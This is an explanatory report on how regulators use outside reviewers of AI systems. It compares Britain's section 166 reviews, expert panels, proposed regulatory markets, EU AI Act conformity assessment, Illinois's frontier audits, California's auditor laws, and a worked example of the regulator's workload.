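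A review normally starts with a concern about one firm, such as unreliable records or signs of money laundering. *SUP 5 Reports by skilled persons*, a chapter of the FCA's rulebook, says that before ordering a report the authority considers whether the firm is cooperative, what the review would cost, whether another legal power would work better, and whether the FCA's own staff have the expertise and time. The FCA usually discusses the plan with the firm and then sends a written notice with the purpose, scope and timetable.

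The firm usually proposes a reviewer, and the FCA approves or rejects the choice. The FCA can also nominate someone or give the firm a shortlist. If the matter is urgent or sensitive, or if one report covers several firms, the FCA may hire the reviewer itself. It checks for conflicts of interest in each case. For example, a consultant who helped build a bank's information system may not be the right person to judge whether the system is adequate. But the FCA can accept the firm's own auditor when that saves money.

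When the firm hires the reviewer, their contract must include terms that protect the FCA. The firm must waive any duty of confidentiality that would stop the reviewer from sharing findings with the FCA. The reviewer must cooperate with the FCA and be free to report serious breaches to it directly. The FCA can enforce these terms in court, and the firm can't change them without the FCA's consent. The firm must also give the reviewer access to its records and provide explanations.

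The firm can normally comment in writing before the report goes to the FCA. This helps to correct factual errors, but it also lets the firm argue for softer wording. The FCA can ask for every draft the firm saw, along with the reviewer's data and working papers, and could use them to check whether a serious finding was removed before the final version. According to the rulebook, it won't need the data and working papers in most cases.

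In R → I → T terms, the contract restores part of the regulator's view of the target. The reviewer also has to satisfy both the firm, which it may lose as a client if it is too harsh, and the FCA, which may not approve it next time if it is too lenient. Losing the FCA's approval matters because few companies do this work. Eleven companies carried out all 31 reviews that the FCA commissioned in 2025/26, according to its *Skilled person reports 2025/26*.

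The FCA seldom hires the reviewer itself, although that version gives it the most control. It did so in only five of those 31 cases. In the next quarter, from April to June 2026, it commissioned eight reviews and left the hiring to the firms every time, according to its *Skilled person reviews*. HSF Kramer's *UK further thoughts on skilled persons reports* (2013), a law firm commentary, complained that the guidance contained very little about how regulators would monitor the quality and cost of the work.

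The 19 section 166 reviews that ended in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, or £2.5 million on average. A CV tool is much simpler than a bank's controls against financial crime, so reviewing one would cost far less, but at the average price, 200 reviews would cost £500 million. Section 166 is plainly a tool for selected cases. It would suit an AI regulator that already suspects a particular provider and lacks the specialists to investigate.

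### Publicly appointed expert panels

A public body can also recruit a pool of outside experts, assign them to reviews and receive their reports directly. It might ask a labour economist and a statistician from a university to examine a CV tool, then decide itself whether the provider has broken the law. The reviewed company does not choose the experts or negotiate with them, even if it pays a fee towards the cost.

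Stein and colleagues expect reviewers to compete more on thoroughness if the state chooses them instead of the company, because the state then decides whether to appoint them again. But many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also work as consultants. A panel for frontier AI would probably face the same problem, as many of the best experts work for the developers or used to.

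Panels are also slow to expand because public tendering takes time and experts may need a security clearance before they can see sensitive material. For the most demanding model tests, Stein and colleagues suggest a joint team of officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. Officials could learn from watching the work, so the public body would lose less of its own skill than if it only received a finished report.

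### How the arrangements compare

The table below also includes licensed private regulators, which have so far only been proposed for AI. They would write detailed rules for their clients as well as check compliance.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who makes the final decision | Who sees the report | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited assessor | Provider, from a list of designated bodies | Provider | Assessor, though the regulator can later remove the product | Provider; regulator on request | Provider for the product; assessor can lose its accreditation |
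| Company employees (FAA) | Company; FAA approves new members at aircraft designers | Company | Company unit on delegated matters; FAA on the rest | Company and FAA | Company; FAA for its oversight |
| Yearly compliance auditor (Illinois) | Developer | Developer | State officials, who decide whether to enforce | Developer; the state and the public get a summary and a redacted version | Developer for breaches; auditor mainly under its contract |
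| Section 166 review | Firm with FCA approval, or the FCA | Firm | FCA | Firm and FCA | Reviewer under the contract; FCA for its decision |
| Licensed private regulator (proposed) | Provider, from a list of licensed bodies | Provider | Private regulator, within its licence | Provider and private regulator; government when it audits | Private regulator, which can lose its licence; government for its oversight |
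| Expert panel | Public body | Public body, from taxes or industry fees | Public body | Public body | Public body |

The reviewed company pays in most of these arrangements, but its influence over the reviewer also depends on who chooses the reviewer. A bank that pays for a section 166 review still needs the FCA to approve the reviewer. A provider that needs a certificate can choose any designated assessor, and the regulator may only find out afterwards.

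A reviewer that wrongly approves a system is rarely the only party responsible. If it approves a CV-screening tool that discriminates, the rejected applicants will usually have to take action against the employer or the tool's provider. The reviewer may lose its accreditation, but only if someone traces the failure to the review, which may take years.

### The regulatory markets proposal

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that private bodies do more than review. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, a frontier developer that would have to buy oversight under the proposal. They argue that governments can't turn general aims into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI. Governments therefore leave the details to standards bodies, where industry engineers do most of the work. Hadfield and Clark object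 that this lets people whom voters can't remove decide political questions, such as what counts as discrimination.

They cite ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as an example. A business that follows it must set objectives such as fairness and document its efforts to meet them. But the business decides for itself what fairness means in technical terms and how to measure it.

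In a regulatory market, the government would decide what AI systems must achieve, and private regulators would work out how. The process would have five steps:

1. The government sets outcomes. They can be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as a ban on hiring practices that put protected groups at an unjustified disadvantage.
2. Companies and non-profit organisations apply for licences as private regulators. Each applicant has to show that its methods achieve the outcomes.
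3. Every provider has to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. It can choose which one, and can switch.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements for its clients and monitors them. It can impose fines if the government has authorised it to do so.
5. The government measures the results and tests samples of the clients' work. It can add conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it.

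Private regulators could take different approaches to the same outcome, whereas an ordinary auditor checks a company against rules that someone else wrote. For CV tools, one private regulator might require balanced training data, another might test the rankings every month, and a third might install software that monitors each ranking as it happens. Because all of them would have to meet the government's outcomes, they would compete on price and convenience. Hadfield and Clark expect the prospect of profit to attract money and engineers to building better monitoring tools. They doubt that governments, which avoid financial risk, would develop such tools themselves.

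The proposal would also let countries keep different rules without making companies deal with a separate regulator in each country. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition. Three check training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one asks panels of citizens to judge test cases. A country that distrusts citizen panels could license only the other six. A company would look for a private regulator licensed in all the countries where it wants to sell, though it might still have to meet different targets in each.

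Their most detailed example concerns the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. An expert group would decide which companies deserve a licence. It would start with the general principle that tests must justify high confidence that a model does not help attackers, then add more specific requirements as the science improved. Non-profit testers such as METR and Apollo Research could then expand with donations or become businesses and raise money from investors.

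### Would regulatory markets work?

Private regulators could compete for clients by being lenient. If two of them charge the same price, a provider may prefer the one that finds fewer faults. Hadfield and Clark argue that licensing prevents this, because a private regulator will lose its licence if its clients miss the required outcomes. They add that competitors have a reason to expose cheating, and that a government can watch five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 AI companies.

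This reply is sound if the government can detect poor results and is prepared to revoke licences, but revocation may be hard to carry out. If a private regulator that oversees a fifth of all CV tools loses its licence, hundreds of employers could be using tools without valid oversight the next day. The government would be tempted to issue a warning instead, and the private regulators would know that. Competitors may not do much to expose a lenient regulator either, since they can't inspect each other's clients and may prefer to keep quiet if they are lenient themselves.

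*Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to study how a government should reward private regulators. In its model, companies and private regulators gradually adopt the strategies that benefit them most. Rewarding private regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour works poorly, because companies adjust their conduct to how closely they are watched, and the regulators then have little reason to invest in better detection. The paper recommends rewarding private regulators by default and withholding the reward when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. This would discourage leniency, but the government would have to repeat some of their work to find what they missed. The model also assumes a government strong enough to make every company use a private regulator.

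Many important outcomes are hard to measure. Hadfield and Clark suggest starting with broad principles and letting experts interpret them and develop more exact measures over time. That seems workable for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents for a government to compare accident rates. It is harder for CV tools, because a government can measure the gap between men's and women's scores but needs legal judgement to decide whether the gap is justified. A strict private regulator's good results may also reflect its clients more than its oversight, because careful providers may prefer a strict regulator.

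The answer is weakest for rare disasters. Suppose the clients of a careless private regulator have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a careful one have a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the careless regulator has about a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with 99% for the careful one. The government could hardly tell them apart by their results. The expert group would have to judge their testing methods instead, which requires the same skills whose scarcity led the government to delegate. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need more technical experts of their own.

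Companies could capture private regulators even if measurement works. Hadfield and Clark respond that companies already capture public regulators through lobbying, personal contacts and control of information, and that several private regulators would at least give a government several sources of data. They attribute two failures of intermediaries, the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the FAA's oversight of Boeing, largely to weak public supervision. The rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors, while the FAA had far too little money for oversight.

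Independent private regulators would improve on the FAA's arrangement because they would not be judging their own employer. But separation is not enough when the client pays and can go elsewhere. The rating agencies were also separate companies, and they took payment from the sellers of the securities they rated. The problem would be worse for frontier AI because there are few potential clients. If five developers shared five private regulators, each regulator would have one client on average, and losing it could mean closing down. Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share, rules that make switching easier and a global market with more customers. Easier switching would strengthen competition, but it would also make a developer's threat to leave more credible.

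Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that their proposal depends on public oversight and can't make up for a lack of political will. Fees from AI companies could cover the cost of routine monitoring, but the government would still have to pay for staff who can test AI systems and challenge a private regulator's results. A market for CV-tool oversight could probably work with a small team of this kind, because there would be many clients and plenty of hiring decisions to sample. For frontier models, the government would need almost as much expertise to supervise the private regulators as to test the models itself.

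## What do current AI laws ask outside reviewers to do?

Most AI laws require little of outside reviewers. The EU uses accredited assessors, but most providers of systems for the uses it lists as sensitive will assess their own systems. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest frontier developers. California will set rules for AI auditors without requiring any company to hire one. The US federal government and Britain rely on voluntary measures.

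### Three routes under the EU's AI Act

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the conformity assessment a high-risk system needs depends mainly on why the system counts as high-risk. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas of use, and Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those for toys, lifts and medical devices.

In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider checks its own system and no notified body takes part. The seven are critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. CV tools belong to the employment group, so their providers use a procedure called internal control:

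1. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. This system consists of the written procedures and responsibilities for designing, testing and monitoring the software.
2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements on matters such as training data, accuracy and human oversight.
3. It confirms that the development process and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.
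4. It signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets the legal requirements.

The provider can then sell the tool. Nobody outside the company has to read the file before the sale, though a national authority may ask for it later. The provider can pay an outside auditor for a second opinion, but that would not replace its own assessment.

Biometric systems are the eighth area. They include software that identifies people in a crowd by their faces, sorts people by physical features or infers their emotions. Providers may use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt in place of those standards. Otherwise, as Jacobs and colleagues explain, a notified body must assess the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It must then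 keep checking that the provider follows the approved quality management system, and it can run additional tests of the AI. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the AI, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

Most of the harmonised standards do not exist yet, so a provider of face-recognition software that wanted an assessment today would have to use a notified body. Once the standards exist, the provider could follow them and assess the software itself. Outside review of biometric systems may therefore become less common as more of the standards are completed.

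AI in a regulated product goes through the product's own assessment procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added. EU product laws build these procedures from eight standard modules, lettered A to H. In Module A, the manufacturer checks everything itself. In Module B, a notified body examines a specimen of the product, and the manufacturer must then ensure that the rest of its production matches. In Module H, the notified body approves the manufacturer's quality system instead of examining a specimen.

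Suppose a ride-on toy car has AI software that stops it before it hits a wall. Under the toy rules, a manufacturer that follows the harmonised standards can assess the car itself (Module A), and one that doesn't needs a notified body for Module B. Because the car uses AI, the manufacturer can keep the self-assessment option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. A program that looks for tumours in scans is different because medical device law requires a notified body for most devices above the lowest risk class, whichever standards the manufacturer follows.

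The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body. But the Commission is responsible for any outside assessment required for a system the AI Office supervises, such as face-recognition software from a company that also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays the notified body directly, and the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly. This resembles the section 166 reviews in which Britain's financial regulator appoints the reviewer and the firm pays.

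### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, because the standards, the national authorities and the assessment system were all late. The most visible change was a delay to the rules for high-risk systems:

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
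| AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on sale by the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly. A CV tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay on the market for years without a conformity assessment, while an identical tool released a month later by a competitor would need one. Most software changes often, so many older tools will eventually lose the exemption. But their providers have a reason to describe each change as minor, and a national authority would have to examine the software to prove otherwise. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

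The amendments also simplify the designation of notified bodies. An organisation that tests medical devices and wants to assess the AI in them might have had to apply separately under the medical device law and the AI Act. It can now submit one application and go through one combined assessment, provided the product law offers that procedure. An organisation designated under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act. This reduces paperwork for testing companies and the authorities that examine them, but it does not train more people to assess AI.

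For 18 months from 27 July 2026, a notified body already designated under one of the product laws can also assess AI in those products without a separate designation under the AI Act. The authorities must already have checked that the body is independent of the provider, had no part in designing the system, works competently and with integrity, and has enough qualified staff. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

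The temporary power is supposed to end about six months before the rules for AI in products apply, so it mainly helps manufacturers who want an early assessment. The law is unclear about whether a body that applies on time can keep working if it is still waiting for an answer in February 2028. The article sets a deadline for the application but no end date for the power, while the non-binding recital 18 describes a power that lasts 18 months. If authorities follow the recital, a slow designation process could stop experienced assessors from working just as manufacturers prepare for the rules to apply in August.

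Two further changes reduce what reviewers will check under the AI Act. First, lawmakers moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. Software that stops a saw when a hand comes near the blade can still be high-risk, but the machinery rules will govern its assessment. The Commission has to add equivalent AI requirements to those rules by August 2028. Second, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where another product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does. It can then lift the overlapping AI requirements for those products. How strictly the Commission judges equivalence will determine whether this removes duplicate work or useful checks.

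### Criticism from inside the assessment system

Jacobs and colleagues mapped the Act's procedures product by product and found that the strictness of an assessment often has little to do with the AI. Product laws assign procedures according to the product's dangers, and legislators wrote most of those laws before anyone expected AI in toys or boats. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product already needs an outside assessment. The Act's classification rule does not account for cases where adding AI makes a formerly harmless product dangerous, although some product laws do.

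Custom-made software for a single patient can belong to the highest risk class of medical devices, because an error in a diagnosis or treatment decision could kill. But medical device law exempts custom-made devices from outside assessment, except for implants in that class. As a result, the AI in such software is not high-risk under the AI Act, and the manufacturer avoids both assessment by a notified body and the Act's requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Jacobs and colleagues call for an urgent correction, but the 2026 amendments to the classification rule did not make one.

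Their other main criticism is that, under some product procedures, a notified body inspects a specimen and never audits the company's quality management system. That can work for a pressure valve, since every valve of the same design should behave the same way. But an AI system that keeps learning may behave differently a year later, and even a fixed system can be too opaque for one inspection to reveal how it will act. Jacobs and colleagues therefore argue that an assessor must know how the company notices and handles unexpected behaviour, and must check again while the system is in use.

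The Commission's first proposal for the amendments would have added an audit of the quality system but removed the compulsory examination of the AI's technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues objected that a notified body working under Module H could then approve a company's procedures without testing the AI. The final regulation largely fixes this problem by requiring both the audit and the examination, along with continued surveillance of the quality system.

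The law requires follow-up checks by notified bodies only for products. The provider of a CV tool assesses its own quality system once, and no notified body later checks whether the procedures work in practice. A CV tool that retrains on recruiters' choices could become more biased after that assessment. The provider must by law monitor the tool after sale, but the first outsider to check whether it does may be an official responding to a complaint.

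Germany's accreditation body employs Jacobs and colleagues and would gain work if more systems needed outside assessment, although they write in a personal capacity. They report that the accreditation standards for notified bodies mostly require the right mix of technical and organisational skills. They therefore see the Act's weak point as the choice of procedure more than the rules on who may carry it out.

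### Illinois: yearly audits of the largest developers

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", which are developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Probably only a handful of companies qualify. A software firm that builds a tool for screening CVs on one of their models does not, even if the tool rejects a large number of applicants.

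The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly enough to exclude discrimination in hiring. As Skadden explains, a single incident would have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, and involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

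From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework explains how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft and who is responsible inside the company. The developer must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on that date or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

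Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) and Wilson Sonsini (2026) limit it to the part of the law about frameworks, while Skadden and Cooley (2026) describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. The difference matters for incident reports, for example, because a separate section of the law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. On the narrow reading, an auditor who found a late report would have no duty to mention it. The narrow reading has somewhat more support, because DLA Piper quotes the law's wording.

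On either reading, the auditor must also explain any material deviation from the rules and assess the company's internal controls, but need not decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Because the developer writes the framework, the audit is much better at detecting violations than weak commitments. A company that sets a high threshold for what counts as a dangerous capability, and follows it, can pass the audit with a model that a stricter competitor would have held back.

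Under the Illinois law, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, though it can impose security and confidentiality rules. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written just before the governor signed the bill, adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, and that the fee can't depend on the result. A lead auditor must sign the report, which must also name the participants and explain their methods.

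The developer receives the full report and has 30 days to release the summary and the redacted version, which also goes to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The developer can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper found no provision that gives either office an explicit right to see the full version, although the developer must keep it for as long as the model is in use plus five years. If the developer redacts the details of a serious weakness the auditor found, officials may need to start an investigation to learn what it was. The law also exempts some of the information from public records requests.

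Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer risks a fine if it skips the audit, fails to publish the required documents, makes misleading statements about its risks or breaks its own framework. A critical report doesn't trigger a fine automatically, but Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could guide regulators and be used as evidence in lawsuits. That possibility could make audits more effective, but it also gives developers a reason to negotiate over the wording of the reports.

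The fines are small for companies of this size. A $3 million fine is about 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest developer the law covers, which earns just above $500 million, and 0.006% for a company that earns $50 billion. The EU's maximum fine for general-purpose models is far higher, at 3% of worldwide turnover. Bad publicity after a poor audit may well worry a large developer more than the fine.

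California and New York have similar laws for the same companies. Both require published frameworks and incident reports, but neither requires an audit. A developer that operates in California, New York and Illinois will therefore have an auditor examine its framework only because Illinois requires it, and officials everywhere will be able to read the published summary.

### California: rules for auditors and no duty to hire one

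California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans unregistered auditors from part of the market.

SB 813 explicitly allows AI developers and users to operate in the state without an IVO or an audit, according to the enacted text reproduced in the legislation tracker GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop application requirements, designation criteria and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. It must also hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

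An applicant will have to show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant employs people with enough technical skill, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. A designated reviewer can lose its designation for misleading statements, poor records, cybersecurity lapses or conduct that casts doubt on its competence.

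The assessed company may pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This bars bonuses for favourable reports, but it does not stop a company from switching to a more lenient IVO the next year or, since audits are voluntary, having no audit at all.

Each IVO must report once a year to the agency and the legislature, summarising its standards and methods and describing relevant changes in its funding and governance. The law doesn't require the report to include audit results or the number of systems that failed. Officials will be able to compare how IVOs say they work, but they could not tell from these reports whether an IVO had passed every client for three years.

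The law does have some effect in court. Suppose a warehouse robot injures a worker, who sues the company that developed its AI. If an auditor had reviewed the AI under a standard identified through SB 813, the company can present the audit as evidence that it took care. The audit is relevant but not conclusive, so the worker can respond that the auditor tested an older version or never looked at the part that failed, and the judge or jury decides how much weight to give it.

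A 2025 draft offered companies far more. Its liability shield would have protected a developer certified by a state-designated private body against claims for injury or property damage. This could have persuaded many companies to volunteer for review, because a successful lawsuit can cost them much more than an audit. But it would also have shifted the cost of a mistaken certification to the victims. In the robot example, the injured worker could have lost the case because of a mistake by an auditor whom the developer had chosen and paid. The final law avoids that result, but it gives companies a much weaker reason to take part.

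AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to the official digest of the enacted bill, reproduced by the news organisation CalMatters in *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 uses the same term for an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI developer or user needs to comply with state law.

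Registered auditors pay a yearly fee, give the agency information that it publishes online and show their registration number in advertisements. They must give each client a report with a signed statement that they followed the law. They can't audit a company if they have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they can't punish employees who report wrongdoing. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some of these rules because the state's accountancy board already supervises them.

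The legislature weakened the limits on employment ties between auditors and their clients. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version forbids them from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who wants to work for a frontier developer could therefore give it a favorable report and apply for a job there a few days later, unless the general independence rule prohibits this.

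Customers also learn less from an auditor's registration than from its designation. The digest of AB 1405 mentions fees, information and rules of conduct, but no test of skill, while SB 813 requires the agency to consider an auditor's expertise when designating it. In 2029, a CV-software company could truthfully advertise an audit by "a state-registered AI auditor" even if the auditor had never tested a hiring tool before, and customers may not know how registration differs from designation.

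### Voluntary measures in Washington and London

The US federal government has no law that requires outside review of frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 gave several departments and security agencies a more active role in managing AI risks, but it relies on voluntary cooperation with companies, according to Wilson Sonsini. A voluntary White House accord followed in September and gave six companies until December to hire an external auditor.

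The accord could produce results sooner than the Illinois audit requirement, which takes effect more than a year later. But the accord's deadline is a promise rather than a legal requirement, so no attorney general can fine a company merely for missing it. A deadline for hiring an auditor also doesn't settle how long the audit lasts or what it examines, which matter most. A three-week audit of one public product would count as external just as much as one that examines unreleased models and internal records.

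Congress may go further. According to DLA Piper, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee independent verification organisations, which large frontier developers would hire as auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of whether a similar system could work there. Illinois already lets developers follow a federal standard instead of its own rules, if that standard matches the state's requirements on catastrophic risk and independent audits. A voluntary accord that requires less would presumably not qualify. A developer that chose the federal standard and then broke it would also violate Illinois law.

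The federal government could also challenge the Illinois audit requirement. The Trump administration opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini considers Illinois's law more vulnerable to a challenge than California's or New York's because it requires audits. When the firm wrote in July, the federal government had not challenged the other two states' laws.

Britain has no general AI law and no general duty to have AI systems reviewed. Its policy is to help grow a private market for "AI assurance", which covers audits, tests, certification and similar services. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, the government decided against setting up a state accreditation scheme straight away, because the technical standards were too immature for reliable certification. It planned instead to bring professional bodies and companies together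 to write a voluntary code of ethics and define the skills AI auditors need, as a step towards professional certification. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

The British approach avoids giving official approval to auditors before anyone knows what good AI auditing looks like. Its weakness is that it relies on customers to ask for audits. A bank or hospital may ask a supplier for an independent report before it buys software, but a provider whose customers don't ask has little reason to pay for one. Existing laws fill some of the gap. Higher-risk medical devices need an outside assessment in Britain too, and the Financial Conduct Authority could use its section 166 power to order a review of a bank's credit-scoring system. Neither the device rules nor section 166 would apply to an ordinary CV tool.

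### How little AI needs an outside review

As of December 2026, none of the new requirements for outside review in the EU, Illinois or California applies yet. Older or broader laws require most of the current compulsory reviews. Medical device rules cover some AI because it is part of a device. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, which use a great deal of AI but are not audited as AI systems. New York City's hiring-audit law is a rare rule aimed directly at a high-risk use.

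Despite the number of new laws, compulsory review will be concentrated on biometric systems without full standards, AI in certain products and a few very large developers. None of the 200 CV tools in the earlier example will need a notified body when the EU's rules apply in December 2027, and none will fall under the Illinois audit or need an audit under California's SB 813. The same is true of stand-alone programs that mark exams or decide who gets a loan. Other countries have chosen differently. Vietnam's AI law, for example, requires conformity assessments, audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before use and after significant changes, according to Cooley.

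| Law or policy | What is mandatory | Who pays | What a failed review leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, seven of the eight listed areas (from December 2027) | Self-assessment; no outside review | Provider | Provider must correct the system before sale; authorities can later impose fines or order it off the market |
| EU, biometrics (from December 2027) | Notified body, unless the provider fully applies standards or common specifications | Provider | No certificate, so no legal sale |
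| EU, AI in products such as toys and medical devices (from August 2028) | The product's own procedure, with AI requirements added; often a notified body | Provider | No certificate where the procedure requires one, so no legal sale |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2028) | Yearly independent audit of large frontier developers | Developer | Publication of a redacted report; possible fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations |
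| California SB 813 (criteria due by January 2028) | No audit | Assessed company may pay | No automatic penalty |
| California AB 1405 (from January 2029) | Registration of auditors who sell covered audits | Auditor pays the registration fee | No penalty for the client under the register's rules; an auditor who breaks them can be removed |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Nothing by law; December deadline for six companies to hire an auditor | Company that hires the auditor | No automatic legal penalty |
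| British assurance policy | No general duty | Whoever orders the review | Depends on the contract or on other laws |

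## How much of a regulator's work does outside review remove?

Outside auditors can take over the slowest part of a review, which is collecting and judging the evidence. The regulator still has to decide which auditors to trust, read their reports and act on what they find. How much work this saves the regulator depends mainly on how many systems the auditors handle and how much of their work the regulator repeats.

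### The work that stays with the regulator

| Task | What the regulator does | What makes the task grow |
|---|---|---|
| Accrediting auditors | Checks their skill and independence at the start and again every few years | Number of auditors |
| Guiding auditors | Explains the criteria, answers questions, announces changes | Number of auditors, pace of change |
| Reading reports | Checks that each report is complete and supports its conclusion | Number of systems |
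| Back-checking | Repeats some of the auditors' work to see whether the result was true | Number of systems, share repeated |
| Handling complaints | Looks into reports of faulty systems or bad auditors, and hears appeals from companies that failed | Number of systems in use, number of mistakes |
| Enforcing | Orders corrections, fines companies, removes auditors | Number of faults found |

The first two tasks can be substantial even in a small scheme. The FDA has let outside organisations review some medical devices since the late 1990s. The FDA's *MDUFA IV Independent Assessment Final Report* (2021), by the consultancy Booz Allen, lists what the agency does to support the nine organisations in the scheme at the time. The FDA decides whether to recognise each organisation and repeats the decision every three years. It also trains their staff, answers questions during reviews, sends out a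 quarterly newsletter, grades individual reviewers and publishes performance figures.

In August 2025, California's Government Operations Agency estimated that the register of AI auditors proposed in an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to a Senate committee analysis available through CalMatters. The money would have paid for a website where auditors could enrol and the public could report misconduct, for staff and maintenance, and for work on complaints and enforcement. That version didn't require the agency to test auditors' skills or read their audit reports, which would have cost more. The final law has a later start date and different rules, so its cost may differ.

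Even the lower figure is half the yearly budget of the federal centre that tests new AI models. The bill allowed the agency to charge auditors for its reasonable administrative costs. If 50 auditors enrolled and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a university spin-off with five employees might not.

### A worked example

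The following numbers are illustrative. A country has 1,000 high-risk AI systems, and 100 of them are defective. A full review takes 300 hours and finds 90% of defects. The regulator has 90,000 staff hours a year.

If the regulator works alone and picks systems at random:

1. It can review 90,000 ÷ 300 = 300 systems.
2. About 30 of those are defective, because one system in ten is.
3. It finds 90% of the 30, so it catches about 27 defects.

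Suppose every provider has to hire an outside auditor. The regulator spends 20,000 hours reading the auditors' 1,000 reports, at 20 hours each, and 10,000 hours supervising the auditors. The remaining 60,000 hours are enough to back-check 200 systems with a full review. The auditors pass somewhere between 900 and 1,000 systems, so the regulator back-checks about a fifth of them.

If the auditors are as good as the regulator:

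1. They find 90 of the 100 defects and miss 10.
2. The back-checks cover a fifth of the passed systems, including about 2 of the 10 that are defective.
3. The regulator finds 90% of those 2, or 1.8 defects.
4. The total is 90 + 1.8, or about 92.

If the auditors find only 20% of defects, they catch 20 and miss 80. The back-checks cover 16 of the 80 and find 14.4, for a total of about 34. More generally, if *a* is the share of defects that auditors find, the number caught is

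100*a* + 100(1 − *a*) × 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 + 82*a*

Delegation breaks even when this equals 27, the number the regulator would catch alone. That happens when *a* is 9 ÷ 82, or about 11%.

| | Caught by auditors | Caught by the regulator | Total caught | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator alone | – | 27 | 27 | 73 |
| Auditors find 90% | 90 | 2 | 92 | 8 |
| Auditors find 20% | 20 | 14 | 34 | 66 |
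| Auditors find 11% | 11 | 16 | 27 | 73 |

The break-even point is so low because the auditors look at every system, while the regulator alone would never open 700 of them. Auditors who miss eight out of nine defects can still match the regulator working alone, but only with back-checks, which then account for more than half of the defects found. Without back-checks, the auditors would have to find 27% of defects to match the regulator.

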